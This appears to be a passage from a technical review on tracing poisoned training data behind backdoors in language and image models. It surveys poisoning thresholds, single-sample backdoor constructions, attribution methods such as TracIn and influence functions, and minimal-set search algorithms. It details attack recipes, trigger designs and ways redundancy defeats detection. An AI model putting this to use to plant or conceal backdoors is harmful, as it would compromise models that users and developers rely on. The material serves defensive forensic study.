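The largest study of this question is by Souly and colleagues (October 2025). They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of data. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of the eight combinations of model size and data amount, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, using three random seeds for each number of documents, for a total of 72 models.

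In the gibberish attack, each poisoned document was the opening of an ordinary text followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Training on 250 of these documents made the attack reliable at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. These documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

The results for fine-tuning were similar. For the Llama model, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the number of poisoned samples needed. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned samples to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German on more than 80% of triggered questions, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples.

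Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results, where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned samples:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

As β grows, the outer exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 1. The β needed for a given success rate depends only weakly on n. Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 samples raises the β needed for 80% success by only about 17%, while raising the success rate from 20% to 80% at n = 1,000 multiplies the required β by about two and a half. If the formula is roughly right, the investigator's choice of t matters much more than a hundredfold increase in data. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well.

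These results resemble a k/N voting gate whose inputs are the N poisoned documents, with k staying roughly constant regardless of the amount of clean data. For the gibberish attack, 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough, so k is between 101 and 250. The experiment can't narrow this range because it didn't test numbers in between, such as 150 or 200.

Checkpoints might narrow the range for k with little extra compute. Halfway through a run with 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data, a model has seen about 250 of them, and Souly and colleagues found that models of different sizes picked up the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents. However, a checkpoint has not been through the rest of the clean training, so this estimate of k may be too low.

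A voting gate is an imperfect model here because it fires for any k inputs, whereas the experiments show only that typical sets of 250 documents worked. Treating the documents as interchangeable is reasonable here because one recipe produced them all. When Souly and colleagues packed more poison into each batch, the models needed more poisoned samples. They suggest that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of successive updates, so ten poisoned samples in one batch have less effect than ten in separate batches. Lowering the learning rate multiplier from 16 to 1 in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments also raised the number needed, from 20 to 90.

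Later work shows that k also depends heavily on the behaviour. Pallakonda and colleagues also found that their hidden command depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than the proportion, but the number was higher. Hu and colleagues planted 250 documents in the pretraining data of five models, and the success rate after post-training was zero in all five. The 92.7% success rate for file paths required about 500,000 documents.

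The evidence that the required number is constant is weaker for this harder attack. With a trigger made of rare characters, 50,000 documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Each figure comes from one run, so the difference may be partly chance. The figure of 250 is for a crude behaviour measured straight after pretraining, and an investigator shouldn't assume it applies to anything else.

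### When one sample is enough

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample* that k can be 1 for linear regression and linear classification. The attacker looks for a direction in which ordinary data hardly vary, such as a spreadsheet column that is almost always zero, and plants one sample with a large value in that direction.

The simplest case is a column that is exactly zero in all the clean data. Let the poisoned sample have the value η in that column, zero elsewhere, and the label 1. Let w be the weight that the regression gives to the column. Training balances the error on the sample against a penalty on large weights, with a constant c setting the balance. At the optimum,

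w + cη(wη − 1) = 0, so w = cη / (1 + cη²).

With c = 1 and η = 3, the weight is 0.3 and the model predicts 0.9 for the poisoned sample. To turn a prediction of −1 into +1, the attacker puts 2/0.3, or about 6.7, in the column. Ordinary inputs have a zero in that column, so their predictions don't change.

The general theorem also covers columns that aren't empty. The attacker must know the size of the training set and the mean and variance of the clean data's total length in the chosen direction, and the labels and outputs must lie within fixed bounds. A strong enough sample then works with a probability as close to 1 as the attacker likes. Peinemann and colleagues conjecture that one sample could backdoor any machine learning model, but their proof covers only linear ones. The proof also relies on a trigger that the attacker can make as large as necessary, and such a trigger has no obvious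 equivalent in text.

The example shows why counting samples can be misleading. If η were 0.1, one sample would give a weight of about 0.1, and it would take four to reach 0.3. An attacker who planted one strong sample and four weak ones would create at least two minimal sufficient sets at that threshold, one containing only the strong sample and the other containing the four weak ones. A plain voting gate cannot represent this because it gives every input the same weight.

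Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, consider a company that has not yet been attacked and wants to know how much poison its training pipeline can tolerate. They train models with increasing amounts of poison and plot the backdoor's success rate. The "resistance point" is where the curve stops steepening and starts to level off or, more simply, where it is halfway between its lowest and highest values.

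Since the company can't know which backdoor an attacker will choose, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use an artificial one that should be easier to learn than any realistic attack. Its trigger covers 5% of the input. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the resistance point was 0.006% of the data, or three images. By searching for better training settings, they raised their models' resistance three to five times, with a small loss of accuracy.

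This gives an investigator a rough, pipeline-specific lower bound on k. If three images are barely enough for the easiest backdoor, a claim that two images caused a subtler one is suspect. The bound is empirical and uses a threshold near 50%, so it would need adjusting for a different t.

### When adding samples weakens a backdoor

All of this assumes coherence, meaning that adding samples never undoes the backdoor. Experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues partly test this assumption, because each larger set of poisoned examples contained all the smaller ones. Across all their runs, the backdoor took hold more often as the number of poisoned examples rose. For particular amounts of benign data, however, it sometimes took hold less often with more poison. They checked the data for errors and attribute these exceptions to the seed. Coherence therefore seems reasonable on average when all the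 poison is made the same way, even if it fails between individual runs.

In the fine-tuning experiments that put the poisoned samples first, training on enough clean samples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. If the suspected samples include those clean samples, f is not coherent, because adding them changes its value from 1 to 0.

Clean data can also help a backdoor. In the digit experiment in *Homeopathic Learning*, the poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a patch, labelled as 7. Adding clean images of the same digits made the patch work better on other digits, such as 5 and 8, probably because a model trained without them can learn to label any 0 or 4 as 7, with or without the patch. A minimum number of poisoned digits was still necessary, however much clean data was added. The effect of clean data doesn't violate coherence, but it means that a minimal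 sufficient set can include samples that no attacker touched.

A second attack can also interfere. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) poisoned image datasets with up to seven backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label. One trigger was a single altered pixel in the corner. When the other attacks were added, this attack's success rate fell from 67% to 35% on CIFAR-10 but rose from 1% to 93% on a dataset of German traffic signs. Alex and colleagues suspect that another attack, which put a larger patch in the same corner, trained the model to respond to that corner.

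With t at 50%, the single-pixel poison was sufficient by itself on CIFAR-10, but adding the other poison made it insufficient, which breaks coherence. On the traffic signs, the single-pixel poison became sufficient only when the other poison was added, which is consistent with coherence. The tables give one figure per condition with no spread over seeds, so chance may account for part of the drop on CIFAR-10, but it is very unlikely to explain the rise from 1% to 93% on the traffic signs.

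For non-coherent systems, fault tree analysts record which events must be absent as well as which must be present. An implicant is a set of such conditions that together guarantee the top event. It is a prime implicant if dropping any one condition removes the guarantee. In a coherent tree, the prime implicants don't require any event to be absent, and they are the minimal cut sets.

Suppose there are three groups of suspect samples. Group a installs the backdoor unless c is present, and group b installs it only if c is present. With ¬ for "not",

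f = (a ∧ ¬c) ∨ (b ∧ c).

When we train on every combination, only {a}, {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, b, c} produce a backdoor. The minimal sufficient sets are {a} and {b, c}. The prime implicants are "a without c", "b with c" and "a with b". The last is easy to miss because it doesn't appear in the formula, but the backdoor appears whenever a and b are both present, with or without c.

The list of minimal sufficient sets does not show this. An investigator who trains on C plus {a} sees the backdoor and might conclude that a caused the one in the deployed model. But if the original data contained all three groups, c would have cancelled the effect of a, and the deployed model's backdoor would have come from b and c. When f is not monotone, a set can therefore pass the sufficiency test and still be the wrong explanation.

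Without coherence, the search also needs more training runs, because each result applies only to the set tested, not to larger or smaller ones. The bracket around k is less reliable too, because success at 250 samples no longer guarantees success at 400.

As a partial remedy, the investigator can strengthen the test f(S) = 1 by requiring S to produce the backdoor whichever other suspects are present. In the example, this rules out {a} but accepts {a, b} and {b, c}. Checking every combination is impractical for more than a few suspects, but the investigator can train on S alone, on all the suspects, and on S plus several random selections of the rest. If the backdoor disappears in any of these runs and a change of seed isn't the cause, the suspects are interfering with one another, and the investigator should report which ones were absent as well as which were present.

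## Narrowing the training set to a list of suspects

At the start of an investigation, every training sample is a suspect. In most of Gao and colleagues' experiments, that means 80,020 files, 20 of them planted. There are more than 10⁵⁰ ways to choose 12 files from that many, so an investigator can't try them all. If f is coherent, the investigator can instead remove files one at a time, putting a file back only if the backdoor fails without it. This would take one round of fine-tuning per file, so 80,020 rounds for the full training set but only 60 for a list of 60 suspects.

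Removing one file at a time, and putting it back before removing the next, won't reveal the poisoned files if the attacker planted more than necessary. If any 12 of the 20 poisoned files are enough, removing one leaves 19 and f stays at 1, just as it does when a clean file is removed. The attack success rate might fall slightly, but probably by much less than it varies between random seeds. Shan and colleagues call poisoning a group effect for this reason.

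When the trigger is a known, fixed string, investigators can start by searching the data for it. This search misses poisoned samples that don't contain the exact string, such as those whose trigger is a writing style, and it returns harmless samples that do. Most research has therefore focused on ranking samples by their effect on the model or by their similarity to what the model did wrong.

### Influence functions and TracIn

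An attribution score estimates how much one training sample contributed to a given behaviour. Most attribution methods calculate it from gradients. The gradient of a model's loss (its error) on an example lists how quickly the loss changes as each weight changes. Training on an example moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on it. If a training sample has a similar gradient to a triggered prompt paired with the attacker's answer, training on the sample also makes that answer more likely.

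Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to machine learning in 2017. They estimate how the loss on a query would change if one sample had been missing from training. In the form given by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, the estimate is

influence of z on q ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ)

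- z is the training sample, and q is the query, which here is a triggered prompt with the attacker's answer.
- n is the number of training samples, and θ stands for the weights of the finished model.
- ∇L(z; θ) and ∇L(q; θ) are the gradients of the loss on the sample and on the query.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the sample's gradient into an estimate of how far the weights would move without it. They move least where the loss curves sharply, because the rest of the data holds them in place there.

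A positive result means that the loss on the attacker's answer would have been higher without z, so z supported the backdoor.

As a simple example, take a model that outputs the same number, w, for every input. Let its loss on a sample with value y be ½(w − y)², so the gradient is w − y and H is 1. Training on the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 gives their average, w = 1. To find out which samples pull the output towards 4, we use a query with the value 4, whose gradient is 1 − 4 = −3. The sample with value 4 has the same gradient, so its influence is ¼ × (−3) × (−3) = 2.25. Each zero has a gradient of 1 and an influence of ¼ × (−3) × 1 = −0.75. Removing the 4 and retraining changes the query's loss by 3.5, while removing one of the zeros instead changes it by −0.94. The formula gets the order and the signs right but underestimates both effects, because removing one sample in four is not a small change.

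Large neural networks cause two further problems. The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which is not generally true of such networks. Also, the Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so any practical method has to approximate it or do without it.

TracIn, by Pruthi and colleagues, does without it. The idea is to follow the training run and, each time the model trains on z, record how far the loss on q falls. Doing this exactly would mean measuring the loss on the query after every step, so in practice the investigator saves the weights at a few checkpoints and adds up an estimate from each:

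TracIn(z, q) = Σₜ (ηₜ / b) ∇L(z; θₜ) · ∇L(q; θₜ)

Here θₜ is the set of weights saved at checkpoint t, ηₜ is the learning rate at that checkpoint, and b is the number of samples in a training batch. The dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and sums the results, giving a large positive number when they point the same way. A training step on z changes the weights by about −(ηₜ / b) ∇L(z; θₜ), so each term estimates how much that step would lower the loss on q. In the one-number example, with checkpoints at w = 0 and w = 1, the sample with value 4 has dot products of 16 and 9, and each sample with value 0 has dot products of 0 and −3.

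The two formulas can rank samples very differently even when both are computed correctly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, compared them on a simple classifier of clothing pictures. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ranking samples by the effect of a single training step and ranking them with the inverse Hessian gave a τ of 0.043. They attribute the disagreement to the methods estimating different quantities. A score depends on the behaviour it measures, the hypothetical change to the sample (removing it or giving it slightly more weight), and how the model is assumed to respond (with one step or a full retraining). For f, the behaviour is an attack success rate above t, and the model is fully retrained without the sample. No score that is practical to compute measures this, so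 a high score is a reason to suspect a sample but not evidence that the backdoor depended on it.

### Choosing which behaviour to measure

Li and colleagues also tested several attribution methods on a backdoored language model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, on 5,000 multiple-choice questions from the ScienceQA dataset. Each answer begins with an explanation and ends with a letter. In one question, the model must choose the living thing from "A: mug" and "B: gorilla".

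The backdoor required a prompt to begin with the words "Review Set" and contain a note about a "calibration protocol". The 500 poisoned training examples met both conditions and paired a correct explanation with the wrong final letter. Another 500 examples had the note but began with "Practice Set" and kept the right answer. The remaining 4,000 had no note. The trained model gave the attacker's answer on 80.9% of prompts that met both conditions, and the right answer on about 94% of the control prompts. Searching the data for the note would have found all 500 poisoned examples, along with 500 harmless ones.

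Li and colleagues scored every training example with each method, using four measures of the model's behaviour on triggered prompts. The answer logit is the raw score the model gives the attacker's letter. The answer margin is that score minus the highest score among the other letters. The response loss averages the loss over the whole response, and the explanation loss averages it over the explanation alone.

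They compared the rankings by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve traced as the list of flagged examples gets longer. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that are flagged. A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1, and a random one scores about 0.1 here because a tenth of the examples are poisoned. In the table, GradSim is a simple method that compares gradients once. TRAK is one of several methods that *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes as compressing each example's gradient to save computation.

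| Measured behaviour | TracIn | GradSim | TRAK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer logit | 0.872 | 0.221 | 0.193 |
| Answer margin | 0.782 | 0.180 | 0.184 |
| Response loss | 0.481 | 0.092 | 0.089 |
| Explanation loss | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.087 |

TracIn's ranking was excellent or useless depending on which behaviour was measured. In the mug example, the poisoned version correctly explains that a mug is not a living thing but then answers A, so the backdoor changed only one letter. If the response is 50 tokens long, that letter accounts for a fiftieth of the average loss, and the other 49 tokens raise the score of any training example with a similar explanation, poisoned or not. The explanation loss leaves the letter out entirely, which explains why it did no better than chance. The response loss's AUPRC varied widely across the three training runs.

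The query must also match the backdoor. When Li and colleagues kept the trigger in the prompt but measured the logit of the correct answer, TracIn's AUPRC fell to 0.061, which is worse than random. When they measured the logit of the attacker's answer but left out the trigger, it was 0.308. An investigator therefore needs to know both the trigger and the response it produces.

The answer logit isn't the best choice for every problem. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues corrupted some training examples by replacing the explanation with one from another question and keeping the answer. GradSim found these with an AUPRC of 0.596 using the explanation loss, against 0.242 using the answer margin. For a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish or switch to German, no single token captures the change, so a loss over the whole response may well be the better measure.

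TracIn's large lead also depended on the model. It scored 0.855 on Gemma-2-9B, but on Llama-3.1-8B, where the attack worked only 49% of the time, it scored 0.464 and TRAK scored 0.450. A method that compares the model's internal representations instead of using gradients did best there, at 0.626, although its results varied widely between runs.

A high AUPRC shows that a method finds planted examples. To check whether those examples had caused the backdoor, Li and colleagues removed the 500 training examples that TracIn ranked highest by answer logit and retrained the model. The removed examples included 84.3% of the poisoned ones, and the attack success rate fell from 80.9% to 5.3%. Removing exactly the 500 poisoned examples brought the rate to 5.0%, which is presumably how often a clean model picks the attacker's letter by mistake.

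These retraining results also give a rough idea of how many poisoned examples the backdoor needed. After removal by TracIn's answer margin, about 126 poisoned examples remained, and the attack succeeded only 5.1% of the time. After removal by LESS, one of the weaker methods, about 382 remained, and the attack still succeeded 80.3% of the time. With t at 75%, only the larger set was enough to sustain the backdoor. However, TracIn had ranked the remaining 126 lowest, so they may have been weaker than average, and a different 126 might have been more effective.

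### Clustering and unlearning

Earlier work on tracing poison avoided scoring samples individually. Shan and colleagues start with the whole training set and repeatedly discard groups that the attack doesn't need. Their method, which they describe as the first for this problem, needs one input on which the attack worked. It has four steps:

1. For each training sample, calculate the gradient that would make the model forget it. The loss for this gradient compares the model's output with a "no knowledge" label, which gives every class the same probability. Only the weights of the final layer count.
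2. Split the samples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. Make the model unlearn one cluster, by fine-tuning it to give the "no knowledge" output on that cluster and the usual labels on everything else. If the attack is no weaker afterwards, discard the cluster as innocent. Otherwise, try the other one.
4. Split what is left and repeat, until there is nothing more to discard.

The condition for discarding a cluster is

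ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y)

where x is the attack input, y is the attacker's label, F is the original model and F⁻ is the model after unlearning. The loss ℓ is low when the model is confident in the attacker's label, so the condition holds when unlearning the cluster leaves the attack at least as strong as before.

The simplest test used BadNets, an attack that puts a yellow square on pictures and gives them the attacker's label. It poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, or about 5,000 images. The original model's loss on the attack inputs averaged 0.09, which corresponds to about 91% confidence in the attacker's label. Unlearning a clean cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (about 98% confidence), while unlearning a poisoned one raised it to 6.91 (about 0.1%), so the two kinds of cluster were easy to tell apart. The method's final list had a precision of 99.5% and a recall of 98.9%.

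Influence functions did much worse on the same attack, with precision and recall below 69%. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Shan and colleagues' method took under two and a half hours on ImageNet and found 99.1% of the poisoned samples. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, its precision was at least 98.4% and its recall at least 96.8%.

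Redundancy can make the discarding condition fail. If each of the two clusters contains enough poison to create the backdoor, unlearning either one could leave the attack intact, and the method would discard poisoned samples as clean. Shan and colleagues tried to provoke this by optimising the poison to form two separate groups. The method's accuracy hardly changed, but they couldn't push the groups far apart, probably because all the samples had the same trigger and target. An attacker who used two quite different kinds of poison for the same behaviour might have more success.

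The method does not seem to work well on language models when very little of the training data is poisoned. Gao and colleagues ran it on their code-completion models, where it missed between 17% and 89% of the planted files. They attribute the misses to the backdoored code looking benign and not forming its own cluster. The amount of poison probably matters too. Twenty files in 80,020 is 0.025% of the data, a share 400 times smaller than in the BadNets test, and splitting a dataset in two is a poor way to isolate such a small group.

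### Correcting for samples the model has already learned

Hammoudeh and Lowd found one reason gradient-based scores can miss poison. When a model assigns high probability to a training sample's label, the loss is close to zero, and so is its gradient. In a classifier with the usual loss, the gradient at the output for the correct label is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that label. A sample with p = 0.99 has an output gradient 50 times smaller than one with p = 0.5. Influence functions and TracIn multiply by this gradient, so a well-learned sample looks unimportant even if the model learned the behaviour from it. Poisoned samples with an obvious trigger are often easy to learn, so these scores can be too low for the samples an investigator wants to find.

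Their correction rescales the gradients so that small ones are not at a disadvantage. To test it, they trained a classifier to separate frogs from aeroplanes, using 10,000 ordinary pictures and 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. When the model classified a new handwritten zero, the training zeros should have been the most influential samples. The standard methods consistently failed to rank them highly, and the correction raised AUPRC by a factor of up to 25. On real attacks, their best method often found every poisoned sample without flagging any clean ones.

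The same penalty may help explain why TracIn did so much better than GradSim in the ScienceQA experiment. GradSim uses only gradients from the end of training, when the model had largely learned the poisoned examples, while TracIn also counts gradients from earlier checkpoints, when the loss on those examples was still high.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's method can also help earlier, when the investigator suspects an attack but doesn't know which inputs it affects. An attack that succeeds with few poisoned samples needs highly influential ones, so inputs with unusually many highly influential training samples are likely targets. Once the investigator finds a target, they can use the same influence scores to help identify the poisoned samples behind it.

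### Tracing insecure code by its content

Gao and colleagues' own method doesn't use the backdoored model's weights or gradients at all. They argue that companies don't keep gradients from large fine-tuning runs. That is less of an obstacle than it sounds, since an investigator with saved checkpoints can recalculate them, but a method that needs only the data and one bad completion is certainly more convenient. It works in three stages:

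1. A separate language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the reported prompt and completion. It writes a "fingerprint" describing the type of vulnerability, the unsafe logic and other ways of writing the same thing, and it extracts the malicious snippet.
2. A code encoder, which turns code into lists of numbers that can be compared, searches the fine-tuning data for similar code and keeps the 500 closest files.
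3. The language model compares each of the 500 with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

In the second stage, the encoder divides every file into functions and scores the file by its most similar one:

score(c, d) = maxᵢ sim(c, dᵢ)

Here c is the malicious snippet, dᵢ is the i-th function in file d, and sim measures how alike their encodings are. The payload is usually a few lines in an otherwise ordinary file, so an average over the file would hide it. Taking the maximum avoids this and also makes the method hard to evade by padding. When an attacker filled the malicious functions with irrelevant code, the method missed only 5% of the planted files.

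Gao and colleagues tested the method on eight attacks involving three kinds of vulnerability, such as connecting to a website without checking its certificate. The method never missed more than 3% of the planted files. Removing the files it flagged cut the attack success rate from as high as 89% to 3% or less in every case. Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents. When they increased the clean data to 8 million files, the method still missed no more than 2% of the planted files.

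The method also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files each time. The paper reports this as a false positive rate of 0.00, since it rounds to zero as a share of 80,000. But most of the attacks planted only 20 files, so more than half of the files on each of those lists were clean. That is acceptable for a shortlist of files to investigate, but it would be alarming if every file on the list were presumed poisoned.

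Many of these clean files may contain the same insecure pattern by accident, since the method searches for that pattern. If so, they could have contributed to the backdoor, but the method can't be used to determine whether they did. It finds files that resemble the bad completion, whereas TracIn estimates a sample's effect on the model. The method can therefore flag files that had no influence on the completion and miss influential samples that don't resemble it.

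### Tracing behaviour that no sample resembles

Fine-tuning a language model on ordinary instructions can make it more willing to comply with harmful requests, even though none of the training examples is harmful and nobody planted them. Resemblance is little help in finding the examples responsible. Reddy and colleagues wanted to find them in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples.

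The main difficulty was cost. A full gradient has one number per weight, and storing a million of them is impractical. Reddy and colleagues calculated gradients only for the last four blocks of a small model with 0.6 billion weights. For each layer, they used random projection to compress the gradient to a table of 32 by 32 numbers. Random projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, which are all that a ranking needs. They then approximated each table by the product of two lists, u and v, with 32 numbers each, so that a layer takes up 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The similarity between a training example z and a query q is

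s(z, q) = Σ (u_q · u_z)(v_q · v_z)

with the sum running over the layers. Processing the whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors.

Reddy and colleagues first tried the method on models with a known cause of bad behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code can lead a model to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They collected such answers from two models and compared their gradients with those of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 similar but secure ones. For a fine-tuned Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. For a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The signal is real in both models, but in Qwen it is too weak to reveal much about any particular example.

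Reddy and colleagues ranked the Tulu 3 examples by gradient similarity to 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset and removed the top 20%. A jailbreak that adds an optimised string to each harmful request then succeeded 37% of the time on a fine-tuned Qwen model, down from 47.7%. Removing the same share of data based on a language model's judgement of its content left the rate at 47.3%. Using gradients revealed patterns that reading the examples did not, such as a tendency for arithmetic word problems and failed tool calls to be among the harmful examples, but Reddy and colleagues describe these patterns as only suggestive.

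They also propose using the method to trace planted poison, but haven't tested it on any. Their safety results show that a behaviour may not have a small cause. Removing about 188,000 examples only weakened the safety behaviour, so any removal set in Tulu 3 is either very large or one that this ranking misses.

### Deciding where the list ends

To turn a ranking into a list of suspects, the investigator has to choose a cutoff. Li and colleagues removed the top 10% in an experiment where they knew 10% of the data was poisoned. An investigator who doesn't know the poisoned fraction can remove the top 20 samples, retrain, and keep doubling the number removed until the backdoor disappears. For 80,020 files, this takes about a dozen training runs at most. The resulting list P satisfies f(∅) = 0, because training on everything outside it no longer produces the backdoor.

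But stopping there can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose again that any 12 of 20 planted files are enough to produce the backdoor. A list with nine of them passes the test, because the 11 it misses can't produce the backdoor. But those 11 are now part of the supposedly clean data C. Adding any one of the nine brings the total to 12, so each looks sufficient on its own. The investigator would conclude that a single file caused the backdoor, and would get the same result if they repeated the test.

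Each poisoned sample missing from the list can make the smallest sufficient set look one sample smaller than it is. In the ScienceQA experiment, TracIn's top 500 left about 78 poisoned examples in the rest of the data, so the count could be off by that many. The investigator should therefore extend the list well beyond the point where the backdoor disappears. They could also leave the next few thousand samples in the ranking out of both P and C, although the test would then use slightly different data from the original training run.

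This reverses the priorities of an investigator who wants to accuse someone. The suspects will be tested further, so including a clean sample adds some training runs, but leaving out a poisoned one can spoil the result.

Even a filter that flags many clean examples can then be useful as a first pass. For example, *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that screens pairs of images and text before training and needs neither the trigger nor the trained model. Over 19 attack set-ups, the method removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In a dataset of a million examples with 1,000 poisoned, similar rates would give a list of about 55,000 suspects, nearly all of them clean. That is too many to test by retraining but few enough for a slower attribution method to rank.

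However the investigator draws up the list, it approximates the full poison set, with some clean samples mixed in:

| Experiment | Planted samples | Planted samples on the list | Clean samples on the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shan and colleagues, yellow square on CIFAR-10 | about 5,000 | about 4,945 | about 25 |
| Li and colleagues, TracIn with answer logit on ScienceQA | 500 | about 422 | about 78 |
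| Gao and colleagues, simplest attack on web-page templates | 20 | about 20 | about 40 |

A smallest sufficient set is usually much smaller than the full set of poisoned samples. For the easiest backdoor that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov could design, three poisoned images were enough to reach the resistance point on CIFAR-10. A yellow square is probably harder to learn, but it is unlikely to need close to 5,000 images. On ScienceQA, 382 of the 500 poisoned examples were enough, and the true minimum could be much lower. There is no estimate for the code-completion attacks, because Gao and colleagues tested only 20 or more planted files.

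## Reducing the suspects to a minimal set

Engineers often find minimal cut sets by converting the fault tree into a binary decision diagram, which is usually faster than top-down substitution. The diagram branches on one basic event at a time and simplifies the rest of the formula on each branch. In the computer's 2/3 memory gate, for example, the branch where M1 has failed reduces to "M2 or M3", and the branch where M1 works reduces to "M2 and M3". Ruijters and Stoelinga list about ten methods for finding minimal cut sets, and nearly all of them work on the gates in this way.

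Neither method helps an investigator, who has no formula to simplify. After choosing to include suspect 1 in the training data, they learn nothing about f until they have also decided whether to include each of the other suspects and trained a model. Building a complete decision diagram would therefore take as many training runs as trying every subset.

The investigator needs algorithms that only test whether a particular set is sufficient. Computer scientists have developed several, mostly to find contradictory requirements or bugs in programs. Marques-Silva, Mencía and Mencía (2024) explain in *The Sets of Power* that these algorithms work for any coherent yes-or-no test. The algorithms can also find minimal removal sets, because the test "removing R prevents the backdoor" is coherent whenever f is.

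### Finding a minimal set with training runs

The simplest algorithm, deletion, removes suspects one at a time and puts each back only if the backdoor fails without it. One pass through the list is enough if f is coherent, because a sample that is necessary in a larger set remains necessary after the set shrinks. A list of 1,000 suspects takes 1,000 tests, whether the final set has five samples or 500.

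QuickXplain, which Junker (2004) introduced in *QUICKXPLAIN*, can discard many suspects with one test. Junker designed it to explain why a customer's requirements for a product contradict each other, but Rodler (2020), in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, describes it for any coherent test. It has three steps:

1. Split the suspects into two halves, A and B.
2. Keep all of A and find out which members of B the backdoor still needs. If A is sufficient by itself, the answer is none. If not, split B in half and treat it in the same way.
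3. Keep only the members of B that step 2 found, and find out which members of A the backdoor needs, again by splitting.

Suppose there are eight suspects, and the backdoor needs samples 2 and 7. The investigator has already checked that all eight together are sufficient. The search then goes like this:

| Test | Suspects in the training data | Backdoor? | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | No | It needs something from 5 to 8 |
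| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | No | It needs 7 or 8 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Yes | Keep 7, discard 8 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | Yes | Discard 5 and 6 |
| 5 | 7 | No | It needs something from 1 to 4 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 7 | Yes | Discard 3 and 4 |
| 7 | 1, 7 | No | Keep 2 |
| 8 | 2, 7 | Yes | Discard 1 |

Deletion would also have taken eight tests, so QuickXplain saves nothing on a list this short. The saving comes from tests like 4 and 6, which on a longer list could discard hundreds of suspects at once. In the worst case, QuickXplain takes about

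2k log₂(n/k) + 2k

tests, where n is the number of suspects and k is the size of the set it finds. With 1,000 suspects and a minimal set of 50, that is about 530. The advantage disappears if the minimal set is large. Once it contains more than an eighth of the suspects, the worst case is worse than deletion.

Repeating each test with different random seeds multiplies these totals. The table lists them for one, five and 29 runs per test, where 29 is the number needed to show with 95% confidence that a set is reliable.

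| Training runs per test | Deletion | QuickXplain, worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | about 530 |
| 5 | 5,000 | about 2,700 |
| 29 | 29,000 | about 15,400 |

With a shortlist of 60 files, like those Gao and colleagues' method produces, deletion at five training runs per test would take 300 runs. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 models for their whole study, so even the smallest of these searches is a large project.

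Mistakes also accumulate over a long search: if one test in a hundred gives the wrong answer, about five of the 530 will be wrong. If a sufficient set fails by chance, the algorithm keeps samples it could have discarded, which leaves the set larger than necessary but does no other harm. The more serious error is when an insufficient set succeeds by chance, because the algorithm then discards samples that the backdoor needs, and every later test starts from a set that is too small. The investigator should therefore retest the final set with new seeds and return to an earlier, larger set if it fails.

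### Delta debugging and the last few samples

Programmers have a similar tool called delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) present in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*. It starts with an input that crashes a program and searches for a smaller one that still crashes it. The algorithm cuts the input into chunks and tests each chunk alone, then tests the input with each chunk removed in turn. If one of these smaller inputs still causes the crash, the search continues from it. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts finer chunks. In *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a preprint of the work, Zeller describes an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when printed. Delta debugging reduced it to a single line in 57 tests.

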